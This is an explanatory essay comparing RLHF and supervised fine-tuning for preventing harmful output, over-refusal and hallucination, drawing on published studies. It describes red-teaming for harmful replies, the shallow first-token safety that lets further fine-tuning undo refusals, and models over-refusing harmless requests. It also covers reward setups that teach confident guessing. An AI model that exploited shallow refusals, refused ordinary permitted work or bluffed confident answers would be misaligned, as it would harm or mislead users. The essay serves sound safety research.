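Models give few bad answers in ordinary use. When Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on customers' prompts, the answers contained too little sexual, violent or denigrating text to show a difference between the models. Developers therefore employ red-teamers, people who deliberately try to make a model give bad answers.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic built an assistant this way. For example, a red-teamer might tell the model that an ex-partner has stopped replying and ask for a message that will frighten her into answering. The model offers two replies, one that contains the message and one that declines and suggests leaving her alone. The red-teamer picks the more harmful reply and continues the conversation from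 there, which may draw out something worse. For training, the developer reverses the choice, so the reply that declined counts as the better one. After training on tens of thousands of such choices, which include many forms of threat, the reward model may give a low score to a threatening voicemail that no rater has read. During reinforcement learning, the policy answers many prompts and becomes less likely to give replies that resemble the threats. Red-teamers can then test the new model, whose remaining weaknesses are different.

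Anthropic only partly completed this loop. Its first batch of data had about 42,000 red-team comparisons and 44,000 helpfulness comparisons. It later retrained its models roughly weekly on comparisons of their latest answers, but those comparisons covered only helpfulness. Almost all the harmlessness data came from attacks on early models.

The loop does not require reinforcement learning. A developer could find the same failures, have someone write a good answer to each prompt and add the results to the demonstrations. Each failure would take more work to fix, and the training would not penalise the bad answer directly. Whether these drawbacks matter depends on how much a small number of good demonstrations can improve the model's behaviour.

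### Supervised ways of keeping content out

Solaiman and Dennison (2021) found in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* that fine-tuning GPT-3 on just 80 questions and answers could do a lot to keep unwanted content out. They chose eight sensitive topics, such as health, violence and injustice, and wrote down the position they wanted the model to take on each. A professional writer then wrote answers of 40 to 340 words. Seventy questions covered broad subjects, including why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. The other ten covered topics the model had handled badly. The answer to "What makes a person beautiful?", for instance, explains that standards of beauty differ between people and cultures.

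Training on good writing alone might improve a model, so the researchers also trained a control on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia with a similar spread of lengths. They tested every model on 40 sensitive questions, with three answers to each. Human raters who did not know which model had written an answer scored how well it matched the intended position. A commercial classifier, the Perspective API, estimated the probability that a reader would find it toxic. The models trained on the 80 answers did best on both measures, and the gain was largest at 175 billion parameters. At that size, the original GPT-3 had the highest toxicity score, and the control scored between the other two. The fine-tuned model lost little ability, scoring within one percentage point of the original on 12 of 18 standard tests and within three on the rest.

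Only 6 of the 40 test questions resembled anything in the fine-tuning set, so the models were not simply repeating those examples. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that fine-tuning drew on similar text in GPT-3's original training data. If so, the 80 answers mostly trained the model to favor certain ways of writing it had already learned.

This is good evidence that SFT can change a model's tone on sensitive subjects, but weaker evidence that it can make bad answers rare. Each model gave only 120 answers, and a model that fails once in a hundred answers has about a 30% chance of giving 120 without a failure. The questions were also sincere, like those a worried teenager might ask, rather than attempts to extract something harmful. When prompted to complete phrases about religious groups, some of the smaller fine-tuned models still produced words about terrorism for Muslims.

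Supervised training can also push text down directly. Unlikelihood training, which Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced, adds a penalty for chosen tokens to the usual loss:

$$L_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{c \in C} \log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y_{<j})\big)$$

Here $C$ is the set of tokens the developer doesn't want at position $j$. If the model gives one of them a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 2.3. If the probability is 0.01, the penalty is 0.01. One version of the method is on-policy because it trains the model on continuations that the model wrote itself. A program penalises the tokens in them that belong to repeated phrases.

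Welleck and colleagues used it against repetition, a common fault in models of the time. When an ordinary model chose the most probable token at each step, 44% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats. Training with both versions of the penalty reduced this to 6%, and adding a search over several candidate continuations reduced it to about 1%, compared with 0.6% in human text. In 82% of comparisons, crowdworkers found the new model's text more natural than the ordinary model's.

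*Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) extends the method to conversation and credits He and Glass with a related technique, negative training, against malicious replies. Choosing $C$ is difficult for harmful text. A short program can detect a repeated phrase, but no list of words can identify harmful advice. "Kill" is a bad sign in some answers but harmless in one about closing a frozen program. The developer needs something that can judge the whole answer, such as a reward model. Negative training and RLHF are therefore more alike than their names suggest, and having a learned model to judge answers matters at least as much as the choice between a supervised and a reinforcement learning update.

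The simplest supervised method is to train the model on written refusals. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added a few hundred harmful requests with safe answers to an ordinary instruction dataset, about 3% of the total, and the models trained on it followed harmful instructions much less often. For a developer whose model has had no safety training, this is a useful first step that needs very little data.

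### RLHF models under attack

Published tests of RLHF involve more hostile users, but few include a good supervised baseline. Anthropic's baseline was trained with a supervised procedure called context distillation. Anthropic gave a model a long prompt that portrayed a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then trained it to behave the same way without the prompt. Crowdworkers preferred the RLHF models to this baseline for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the baseline was not trained on human demonstrations of how to handle a hostile user, so Anthropic could have built a stronger SFT model.

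*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot trained to follow 23 rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to have a body. Participants received one rule and tried to make the chatbot break it. Their conversations were used to train a model that estimates the chance that a reply breaks a given rule. Reinforcement learning used these estimates alongside a reward model for general preference. In the final test, people trying to trick Sparrow got it to break a rule 8% of the time. The underlying model, guided only by a prompt, broke the rules about three times as often.

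That comparison overstates the effect of RLHF, because the baseline was prompted but not fine-tuned, and Sparrow also generated several candidate replies and sent the best-scoring one. Even so, an 8% rate of rule violations under deliberate attack was low for 2022, and dividing the task into rules made it easier to see what had gone wrong.

Meta began safety training with adversarial prompts and hand-written safe answers. *Llama 2* reports that after a few thousand of these, the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the annotators' own, so here too Meta switched from demonstrations to comparisons. It trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. It used the safety score when a prompt came from the safety set or an answer's safety score fell below a fixed threshold, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

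In one experiment, Meta kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and gradually increased the number of safety examples from zero to about 100,000. Average safety scores rose, the cluster of very unsafe answers gradually disappeared, and average helpfulness held steady. But the scores came from Meta's own reward models, which are a poor independent check on a model trained with the same kind of data. The red-teaming results are more convincing. Over several rounds of attack and retraining, the number of prompts per person per hour that drew a violating answer from the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 1.8 to 0.45. These rounds combined every kind of retraining, so they are better evidence for repeated testing and retraining than for RLHF over SFT.

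### The toxicity tests on InstructGPT

In the most direct comparison of the two methods, RLHF did worse than supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues gave their models the openings of 5,000 passages from RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset, and scored the continuations with the Perspective API. They chose openings across the whole range from mild to vicious, which raises all the scores. In some runs they also instructed the model to be respectful, and in others to be biased. The average scores for the 175-billion-parameter models were as follows.

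| Model | No instruction | Told to be respectful | Told to be biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| SFT | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.256 |
| InstructGPT (RLHF) | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3, and the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model was the least toxic of the three. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 and matched the SFT model. When instructed to be biased, it was far more toxic than either. This gap was even larger among the 6-billion-parameter models, where InstructGPT had a toxicity score of 0.512, compared with 0.261 for GPT-3 and 0.250 for SFT.

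Human ratings on 1,729 of the openings showed the same pattern. Labellers judged InstructGPT less toxic than GPT-3 with the respectful instruction and about equally toxic without it. They rated the SFT model least toxic, but they also liked its continuations least and thought the text followed least well from the openings. The researchers suspected that many of these continuations were very short or degenerate. A model that writes nothing gets a perfect toxicity score, so this result does not make SFT the better safety method. But it leaves no basis for claiming that RLHF inherently reduces toxicity.

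The rows of the table show that switching from the respectful instruction to the biased one moves GPT-3's score by 0.05, the SFT model's by 0.06 and InstructGPT's by 0.20. RLHF had made the model follow instructions, including instructions to be unpleasant, because the labellers had put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness in the training data. The researchers call this compliance with harmful requests perhaps the greatest limitation of their models, and they suggest that the same technique could teach refusals if labellers sought out the worst behaviour and marked it down. Anthropic and DeepMind did roughly that in the same year. RLHF suppresses what developers tell raters to mark down, and the model may produce more of anything the developers forget to include.

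### Refusing too much

Once raters mark down harmful answers, models start to refuse harmless ones too. Bai and colleagues noticed that some of their earlier RLHF models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed mild displeasure. They blamed this on optimising too much for harmlessness relative to helpfulness. Their data collection also contributed, because red-teamers chose the more harmful of two replies. The model therefore learned what to avoid but saw few examples of a very good response to a difficult request.

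Llama 2 had a milder form of the problem. With all the safety data included, it wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts, but 27% of 210 harmless prompts that Meta had written to sound dangerous. One was a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a kind of toffee.

Outside researchers found the same thing on a larger test. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe prompts that share words or structure with unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model refused 38% of them outright with Meta's original system prompt, a standing instruction that told it, among other things, to be safe. Without that prompt, it refused 14%. More than half of the outright refusals therefore depended on text that any developer could delete, so not everything a deployed model does should be attributed to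 its training.

SFT produces over-refusal too. Bianchi and colleagues found that models trained on too many safety demonstrations began to refuse safe requests that resembled unsafe ones. If every training example containing the word "bomb" ends in a refusal, a model can fit the data by refusing whenever the word appears. Developers using SFT can correct this by adding harmless lookalikes with helpful answers, while those using RLHF can include the lookalikes among the prompts and have raters mark down needless refusals. RLHF has some advantage because its comparisons can target both the needless refusals and the harmful answers that the latest model produces, but only if someone collects them.

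### Safety in the first few words

Safety training can be shallow as well as excessive. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models with their base models, token by token, on harmful answers. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. Base models with no safety training also behaved almost as safely as the chat models when they were made to begin their answers with the opening of a standard refusal, such as "I cannot". Much of the chat models' safety evidently came from learning to open with a refusal.

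This makes the protection easy to break. A chat model that starts by complying, for any reason, may continue to comply, and a small amount of further fine-tuning can undo its tendency to refuse. Qi and colleagues trace several known kinds of attack to this weakness.

The ideal RLHF policy rescales each answer's SFT probability according to its reward. If every answer that complies with a harmful request receives the same low score, all of these answers become less likely by the same factor, and their probabilities relative to one another don't change. Once the policy has begun to comply, it will therefore continue exactly as the SFT model would have.

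To train a model to stop partway through a bad answer, developers need a reward model that scores an answer that starts badly and turns back above one that starts badly and continues. The policy also has to write answers that turn back during training, and a policy that already refuses from its first word will almost never do so. On-policy training is useful for finding a model's current failures, but it gives the model little practice at recovering from bad starts it no longer produces by itself.

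SFT can give a model practice in recovering from a harmful start, because a writer can begin a demonstration from any situation. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal, and it became considerably more robust to several of the attacks. RLHF's advantage over SFT is therefore less general here than the argument about unforeseen bad answers suggests. RLHF is good at correcting what the model already does, but demonstrations can cover situations that would never otherwise arise in training.

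### Scoring help and harm separately

Much of the over-refusal in early systems came from combining helpfulness and harmlessness into a single score. If a request has both a harmless and a harmful use, an SFT model might respond with detailed instructions that could do damage, safe general advice, or a flat refusal. Raters who judge only harm have no reason to prefer the safe advice to the refusal, while raters who judge only helpfulness will favour the detailed instructions.

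Safe RLHF, which Dai, Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, collects the two judgements separately. It trains a reward model $r$ for helpfulness and a cost model $c$ for harm, and asks for the most helpful policy whose average cost stays within a limit $\tau$:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^{\text{SFT}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le \tau$$

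The solution has the same form as before, with $r - \lambda c$ in place of the reward. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily harm is penalized. Raising it never increases the average of $c$, so a developer can search for the right value, which is the lowest one that keeps the policy within the limit. With illustrative scores and $\beta = 1$, the three answers are as follows.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harm | Policy trained on harm alone | Policy trained on helpfulness alone | Policy trained on both, λ = 1 |
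|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaging detail | 3 | 4 | 0.9% | 70.5% | 4.2% |
| Safe advice | 2 | 0 | 49.5% | 25.9% | 84.4% |
| Flat refusal | 0 | 0 | 49.5% | 3.5% | 11.4% |

The policy trained only on the harm score refuses half the time, although a safe and useful answer is available. The policy trained on both scores mostly gives that answer. Its average harm score is about 0.17, so $\lambda = 1$ is the right weight for a limit of 0.17. Doubling $\lambda$ would cut the harmful answer to less than 0.1% of responses and leave refusals at about 12%.

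*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that included Safe RLHF, SFT, a relative of DPO and several ways of steering a model without retraining it. Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. The tests used two models of about 3 billion parameters and 1,024 prompts, and the ranking held whether specialised scoring models or a GPT model judged the responses. The SFT baseline was trained on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, rather than on demonstrations written for safety. The result therefore shows how much Safe RLHF adds to ordinary SFT, but not how it would compare with SFT on a careful set of refusals and safe answers.

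The GPT judge also did not separate helpfulness from harmlessness well. Its ratings for the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models. A developer who replaces human raters with a general-purpose model may therefore collect two scores that measure largely the same thing.

A limit on average cost can be met on the training prompts and exceeded on new ones. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with this by holding back some prompts for a final test. From the costs of the model's answers on $m$ of these prompts, they calculate an upper bound on the true average:

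$$U = \bar{c} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average cost in the test, $s$ is the standard deviation and $t$ depends on how much confidence the developer wants. If $U$ is above the limit, the procedure returns no model at all. Because a model that only just met the limit in training would often fail, training uses a stricter limit than the test does. The guarantee covers the average cost as the cost model measures it, on prompts like those in the test. A harmful answer that the cost model doesn't recognise passes unnoticed, and an average can look fine while a few answers are terrible.

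*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a related change in a deployed model, OpenAI's GPT-5. Earlier OpenAI models were trained to judge whether a request was acceptable, then either comply fully or refuse. That works badly for questions in biology or computer security, where a student and an attacker may use the same words. GPT-5's training judges the answer instead, multiplying a score for helpfulness by a score for safety. A dangerous answer scores zero however useful it is, while an answer that declines part of the request can still get credit for helping with the rest. In OpenAI's own comparison with its earlier model o3, GPT-5 was safer on requests with both good and bad uses, its remaining failures were less serious, and it was more helpful. OpenAI changed the demonstrations as well as the reward, so some of the improvement is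 due to SFT.

### Starting before fine-tuning

Both methods start with a base model already trained on a great deal of harmful text, and some recent work tries to change that. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues filtered the training data of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, rewrote some of the harmful material in a safer context and added examples of refusals from the start. On standard safety tests, the share of successful attacks fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, with no loss on general tasks.

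*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed documents related to biological weapons from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models remained ignorant of the subject through up to 10,000 steps of further training on it, far more than it takes to remove a learned refusal. Filtering did not help when the prompt contained the dangerous information, because the models could use it from there. Filtering also suits only knowledge that almost no user needs. A model needs the words for insults, threats and medicines, so a developer still has to teach it when to use them.

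## Answering only what the model knows

Whether a model should answer a factual question depends on what that model knows, whereas an insult is unwanted from any model. If a user asks for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, a model that learned it in training should answer *Solo*, and a model that didn't should say that it doesn't know. If the second model answers anyway, it will probably invent a title, which researchers call hallucination. Some researchers see hallucination as the best theoretical reason for using reinforcement learning, because supervised fine-tuning seems to train a model to guess.

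### Why imitation might teach guessing

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the researchers behind InstructGPT, set out the argument in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg wrote it up the same month in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023). The Decoder, a technology news site, gives Schulman's examples. In one, a demonstration gives the genre of *Star Wars* as science fiction. The base model has almost certainly learned this already, so the demonstration trains it to state information it already has. In another, a demonstration gives the title of the Han Solo film to a model that never encountered it in training. The answer is correct, but the model cannot derive it from the question, so it learns to produce something that looks like a title when it lacks the information.

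The argument relies on SFT rewarding the demonstrator's answer whether or not the model knows it, which it does because the loss depends only on the probability of the demonstrated tokens. It also assumes that the people who write demonstrations can't see what the model knows, so they can't leave out the questions that would teach it to guess. Finally, it assumes that the model learns from those questions to guess on others. Goldberg points out that memorising one film title would do no harm, but developers fine-tune a model so that it generalises beyond the few thousand answers it is shown.

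For reinforcement learning to do better, the model needs some internal sign of whether it knows an answer. Schulman thinks models have one, at least for simple questions. The reward must also depend on whether the answer is correct. A model that makes things up will then score badly in the long run, even if a few of its guesses are correct.

Goldberg says the argument "provably holds", but only the premise about the loss can be proved. The other premises are claims about how models and raters behave. He limits the argument to questions that the model must answer from its own knowledge, which excludes creative writing and summaries of a supplied text. He also counts as reinforcement learning any method that scores the model's own answers with an external function, so the argument doesn't favour PPO or any other particular algorithm.

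An earlier Alignment Forum post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, makes a broader version of the point. Behavior cloning is another name for training on demonstrations. A demonstrator who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator. A model trained to imitate her will rarely use one either, even if its own arithmetic is usually wrong. It copies the confidence of a more knowledgeable person, and nothing in its output shows the user that this confidence is misplaced. A model can also look things up needlessly because its demonstrator had to.

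### When a guess pays

A small example shows how a reward can teach a model when to answer. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −2. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward for answering is

$$p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$$

This is above zero only when $p$ is above two-thirds, so the model does best to answer when it is more than two-thirds confident and otherwise abstain. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives the general rule that if the penalty for a wrong answer is $\lambda$, the threshold is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The paper suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which put the thresholds at 50% and 99%.

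If a wrong answer carries no penalty, the threshold is zero. Answering then has an expected score of $p$ and abstaining scores 0, so even a wild guess is worth making. Suppose a model faces 100 questions of three levels of difficulty.

| Number of questions | Chance of being right | Expected reward for answering if errors cost 2 | Expected reward for answering if errors cost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
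| 50 | 90% | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 60% | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 10% | −1.7 | 0.1 |

With no penalty, the model should answer everything and get about 60 right and 40 wrong. With the penalty, it should answer only the 50 easy ones and get 45 right and 5 wrong. The penalty prevents 35 errors, but the user loses 15 correct answers. Whether that is a good trade depends on what people use the answers for, so the developer has to choose $\lambda$.

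SFT has no such threshold. A demonstrator who knows all 100 answers will write all 100, and a model that imitates her will attempt them all.

But reinforcement learning also teaches guessing if the reward is wrong. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) notes that the standard reward for short factual questions is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an honest expression of doubt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues made a similar complaint about benchmarks. Most of the ones developers compete on give no credit for "I don't know" and deduct nothing for errors, so a model that guesses will outrank an equally knowledgeable one that abstains. They proposed stating the penalty for errors in the question, so that the model can work out how sure it needs to be before answering.

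### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

Some readers of Goldberg's post doubted that SFT teaches guessing. They argued that fine-tuning usually adjusts all of a model's parameters, so a model trained on a demonstration containing the title *Solo* may simply learn the title, as it would have in its original training.

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested this by varying the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts the model didn't already know, then asking it questions without giving it any documents to consult. The model learned the new facts much more slowly than it learned examples that agreed with its existing knowledge. As it eventually learned them, its tendency to give false answers to other questions rose in proportion. Fine-tuning can therefore add facts, as the sceptics said, but with the side effect Schulman described. Because the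 model learns unfamiliar examples slowly, stopping training before it has absorbed them could be a simple precaution.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two other findings about the cause. Kang and colleagues found that when a fine-tuned model meets an unfamiliar question, it imitates the responses given to unfamiliar questions in its training data, which is close to what Schulman predicted. Sun and colleagues found that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts. For example, a model that has just learned the film title *Solo* might give it as the title of a different film. A better policy about when to answer might not fix this second problem, since the model could be confidently wrong.

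The same reasoning applies when a developer trains one model on another's answers. Schulman predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more, because it knows fewer facts than ChatGPT. Goldberg adds that such a model may learn to say "I don't know" about things it does know, because the larger model didn't know them.

### Can demonstrations teach abstention?

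The weakest premise is that a developer can't tell what a model knows. For questions with known answers, the developer can ask the model each question several times before fine-tuning and count how often it is right. The demonstrations can then give the answer where the model is usually right and "I don't know" where it is usually wrong. If the cut-off is two-thirds, SFT trains the model toward the same policy as the reward of −2 for errors.

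Zhang, Diao and colleagues tried a version of this in *R-Tuning* (2023). They split the training questions by whether the model answered them correctly, then taught it to express certainty about those it got right and uncertainty about the rest. This made the model better at declining questions it couldn't answer, including questions from tasks outside its training data. The finding by Kang and colleagues helps explain why this works, since changing the responses attached to unfamiliar training examples changes how the model later responds to unfamiliar questions.

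So Goldberg's claim that developers must use reinforcement learning to get truthful answers is too strong. Demonstrations written without regard to the model's knowledge do have the problem he describes, but checking the model's own answers before writing them largely avoids it. The check does go out of date as training changes what the model knows, whereas reinforcement learning keeps scoring the current model. The check is also hard to apply to a long answer that contains twenty facts, only some of which the model knows.

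### Rewarding "I don't know"

Goldberg foresaw two difficulties with reinforcement learning. A model may learn to abstain all the time because abstaining is safe. And if a model never says "I don't know", training has no such answers to reward, so he suggested doing some SFT on them first. Schulman divided the work between the two methods in much the same way, using demonstrations to teach the model how to express doubt and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so.

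Recent experiments have run into both problems. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" on multiple-choice medical questions. With a reward of 0.3, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 declined 41% of the questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. That is a drop of only 22 points, so refusals may have replaced correct answers on up to 19% of the questions. A smaller model, Granite 3.3, almost never declined when the reward was −0.5 and declined every question when it was 0.3. On open-ended questions, reinforcement learning alone failed to reduce hallucination, mainly because the starting model said "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it.

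The reason for the second failure is easiest to see in group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This reinforcement learning algorithm has the model answer the same question several times and compares each reward with the group's average. *TruthRL* (2025) uses it with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an uncertain one and −1 for a wrong one. Suppose the model gives three wrong answers and one "I don't know". The average reward is −0.75, so "I don't know" scores above average and becomes more likely. If wrong answers also earned 0, all four rewards would be equal and the model would learn nothing from the group. If three answers are right and one is "I don't know", the average is 0.75 and "I don't know" becomes less likely. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions it mostly gets wrong and to answer those it mostly gets right.

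When all four answers are "I don't know", they all earn 0 and none is above average. Training then has no way to move the model away from abstaining, even on a question it could have answered. *KARL* (2026) calls this "abstention collapse" and reports that fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 can cause it.

One remedy is to vary the reward for abstaining. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), researchers train models that search for information. They first estimate how often a version that never abstains gets each question right. If the estimate, after an adjustment, is $p^*$, the reward for refusing is $1-p^*$, which is small for questions the model usually gets right. Answering is therefore the better choice only when $p^*$ is above one half. The training program also adjusts the reward if the model refuses too often or too rarely across a batch.

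*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* takes a simpler approach, giving a reward of 1 for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. A model could collect the full reward by never answering, but the KL penalty prevents this. Under the formula for the ideal RLHF policy, training doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of two answers with the same reward. Suppose a model starts by saying "I don't know" 4% of the time on every question, and on a question it knows, it is correct 90% of the time and wrong 6%. Once the wrong answers have almost vanished, it is correct on that question 96% of the time. On a question it never gets right, it almost always says "I don't know". In the experiment, Qwen3-8B went from rarely abstaining to abstaining on 55.2% of PopQA, a set of factual questions, and 27.5% of GPQA, a set of hard science questions. It abstained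 mainly where it would otherwise have been wrong, and a moderate KL penalty preserved its accuracy.

These results are good evidence that a reward for correctness can teach a model roughly which questions it can answer correctly. But all of these rewards rely on a reference to check the answer against. RLHF instead uses a reward model fitted to people's comparisons, and that model may also lack the information needed to score the answer correctly.

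### What happened with InstructGPT

The best-known result on RLHF and invented information comes from InstructGPT, and it doesn't fully support either side. Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a passage, where answers should use only information in the prompt. Labellers found invented material in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's. However, GPT-3 had no fine-tuning, so the drop could have come from SFT. OpenAI's January 2022 announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, compares InstructGPT with SFT models, combining the results for all three model sizes.

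| Model | Answers with invented material | Answers appropriate for a customer assistant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% | 81.1% |
| SFT | 7.8% | 88.0% |
| InstructGPT | 17.2% | 90.2% |

InstructGPT invented material more than twice as often as the SFT model. The figure for InstructGPT is a little lower than the paper's 21%.

A reader raised this under Goldberg's post, citing a chart in the paper and asking why people now said that SFT causes hallucination and RLHF reduces it. Another replied that the chart combined model sizes, and that the appendix shows SFT hallucinating less only at 175 billion parameters, by a smaller margin than RLHF's lead in following instructions and constraints. The announcement's figures make this reply hard to accept in full. If the mix of sizes was similar for each method, an overall hallucination gap of 9 points means a gap of at least 9 points at one size, while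 RLHF's overall lead in appropriateness is only about 2 points. Even a tie on hallucination would not support the claim that RLHF reduces it.

This doesn't refute Schulman's argument, because closed-domain tasks are among those that Goldberg leaves out. The facts are in the prompt, so a demonstrator has no private knowledge for the model to fake. The SFT model's answers may also have been shorter, with less room for additions. One published sample suggests how RLHF might encourage additions. The task is to write a shopping list from a recipe that doesn't give quantities. The labeller's demonstration names nine ingredients, without amounts. InstructGPT's list includes eight zucchini, a pound of ground beef and a cup of shredded cheese. Those amounts are invented, but a labeller choosing between the two lists might well prefer the one that looks more useful in a shop.

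TruthfulQA comes closer to the questions Schulman had in mind. It has 817 short questions, many about popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Ouyang and colleagues asked the questions after six worked examples, then again with an added instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. They used specially trained models to grade the answers for truth and informativeness. The last two columns below are differences between their published shares for the 175-billion-parameter models.

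| Prompt and model | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Examples only** | | | |
| GPT-3 | 25.1% | 3.3% | 71.6% |
| SFT | 27.1% | 24.4% | 48.5% |
| InstructGPT | 68.9% | 2.3% | 28.8% |
| RLHF without the pretraining term | 75.2% | 0.3% | 24.5% |
| **Told to answer only if certain** | | | |
| GPT-3 | 24.2% | 19.6% | 56.2% |
| SFT | 20.6% | 64.6% | 14.8% |
| InstructGPT | 31.5% | 29.5% | 39.0% |
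| RLHF without the pretraining term | 58.8% | 35.6% | 5.6% |

With the examples alone, RLHF did much better than SFT because InstructGPT gave the right answer more often, not because it had learned to abstain. The SFT model gave a true but uninformative answer about a quarter of the time, while InstructGPT hardly ever did. Perhaps the pretraining data contained both the myth and the correction, and comparisons taught the model to prefer the correction.

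The models ranked differently when instructed to be certain. The main InstructGPT model then gave more than twice as many false answers as the SFT model, while the version without the pretraining term gave the fewest of all. Model size also affected the results. With the examples alone, InstructGPT led SFT in true and informative answers by 42 points at 175 billion parameters and 21 at 6 billion, but only 2 at 1.3 billion. A developer couldn't infer from these results that adding RLHF will make a given model more truthful.

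### Raters, confidence and calibration

Human raters are the most likely weak point in the argument. Schulman himself said that RLHF relies on "what's convincing, what sounds right", and that labellers often lack the information to check a claim. If a rater catches only half of the wrong answers and treats the rest as correct, then under the earlier rewards of 1, 0 and −2, a wrong answer earns −0.5 on average, and the threshold for answering drops from two-thirds to one-third. If the rater catches a third of them or fewer, guessing always scores at least as well on average as not answering.

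Comparisons also fail to show how much better one answer is than another, even when raters make no mistakes. Everyone may agree that a correct answer beats "I don't know", which beats a wrong answer. That ranking is the same whether the penalty for an error should be 2 or 0.1, but the confidence threshold for answering is 67% with the first penalty and 9% with the second. Schulman described this sort of limit when he said that OpenAI's reward model could predict which of two answers was better but didn't give a useful signal of how much better.

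Raters may also respond to the tone of an answer. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* lists confident-sounding answers among those that can score well without being more helpful. Diogo Almeida, who worked on InstructGPT, argued in a 2026 talk that a reward model can easily recognise and penalise visible doubt, so the language model learns to sound sure. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a summary of the talk, gives no measurements for this, and Almeida's company sells a competing approach. InstructGPT, by contrast, hedged too much. RLHF seems able to push a model towards either bluster or hedging, depending on what raters like, and a user cannot tell from either style whether the answer is true.

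A model can also know what it knows in the sense of being calibrated, which means that the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* argues that reinforcement learning encourages calibration, because an overconfident model loses reward. With a suitable penalty for errors, that holds for the decision whether to answer, but not for the probabilities themselves. Suppose a calibrated model gives 70% to one answer and 30% to another, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is then 0.7 for the first answer and 0.3 for the second. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy multiplies the odds in favour of the first answer by $e^{0.4/0.1}$, or about 55. This raises the answer's probability to 99%, although it is still right only 70% of the time.

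OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 shows that the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice exam questions closely matched its accuracy, and that the match was much worse after post-training. The report compares the base model with the finished one, so it doesn't separate the effect of SFT from that of RLHF.

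## Setting and changing the target behaviour

A developer can write the reward for a short factual answer as a rule, such as 1 for a correct answer and −2 for a wrong one. Nobody has a comparable rule for tact or a friendly tone, although most people notice when a reply lacks them.

RLHF lets a developer set such a goal without defining it. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues showed labellers a passage from a book with four short continuations and asked them to choose the most "positive and happy" one. The labellers had a few lines of instructions and about 50 examples. After a model was trained on about 5,000 of their choices, labellers from the same pool preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. Training on 20,000 choices did no better. The researchers also trained a model using a ready-made definition of positivity, a classifier that had learned to tell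 good Amazon reviews from bad ones. Labellers preferred the model trained on human choices 77% of the time, so positivity in product reviews was evidently an imperfect guide to happiness in fiction.

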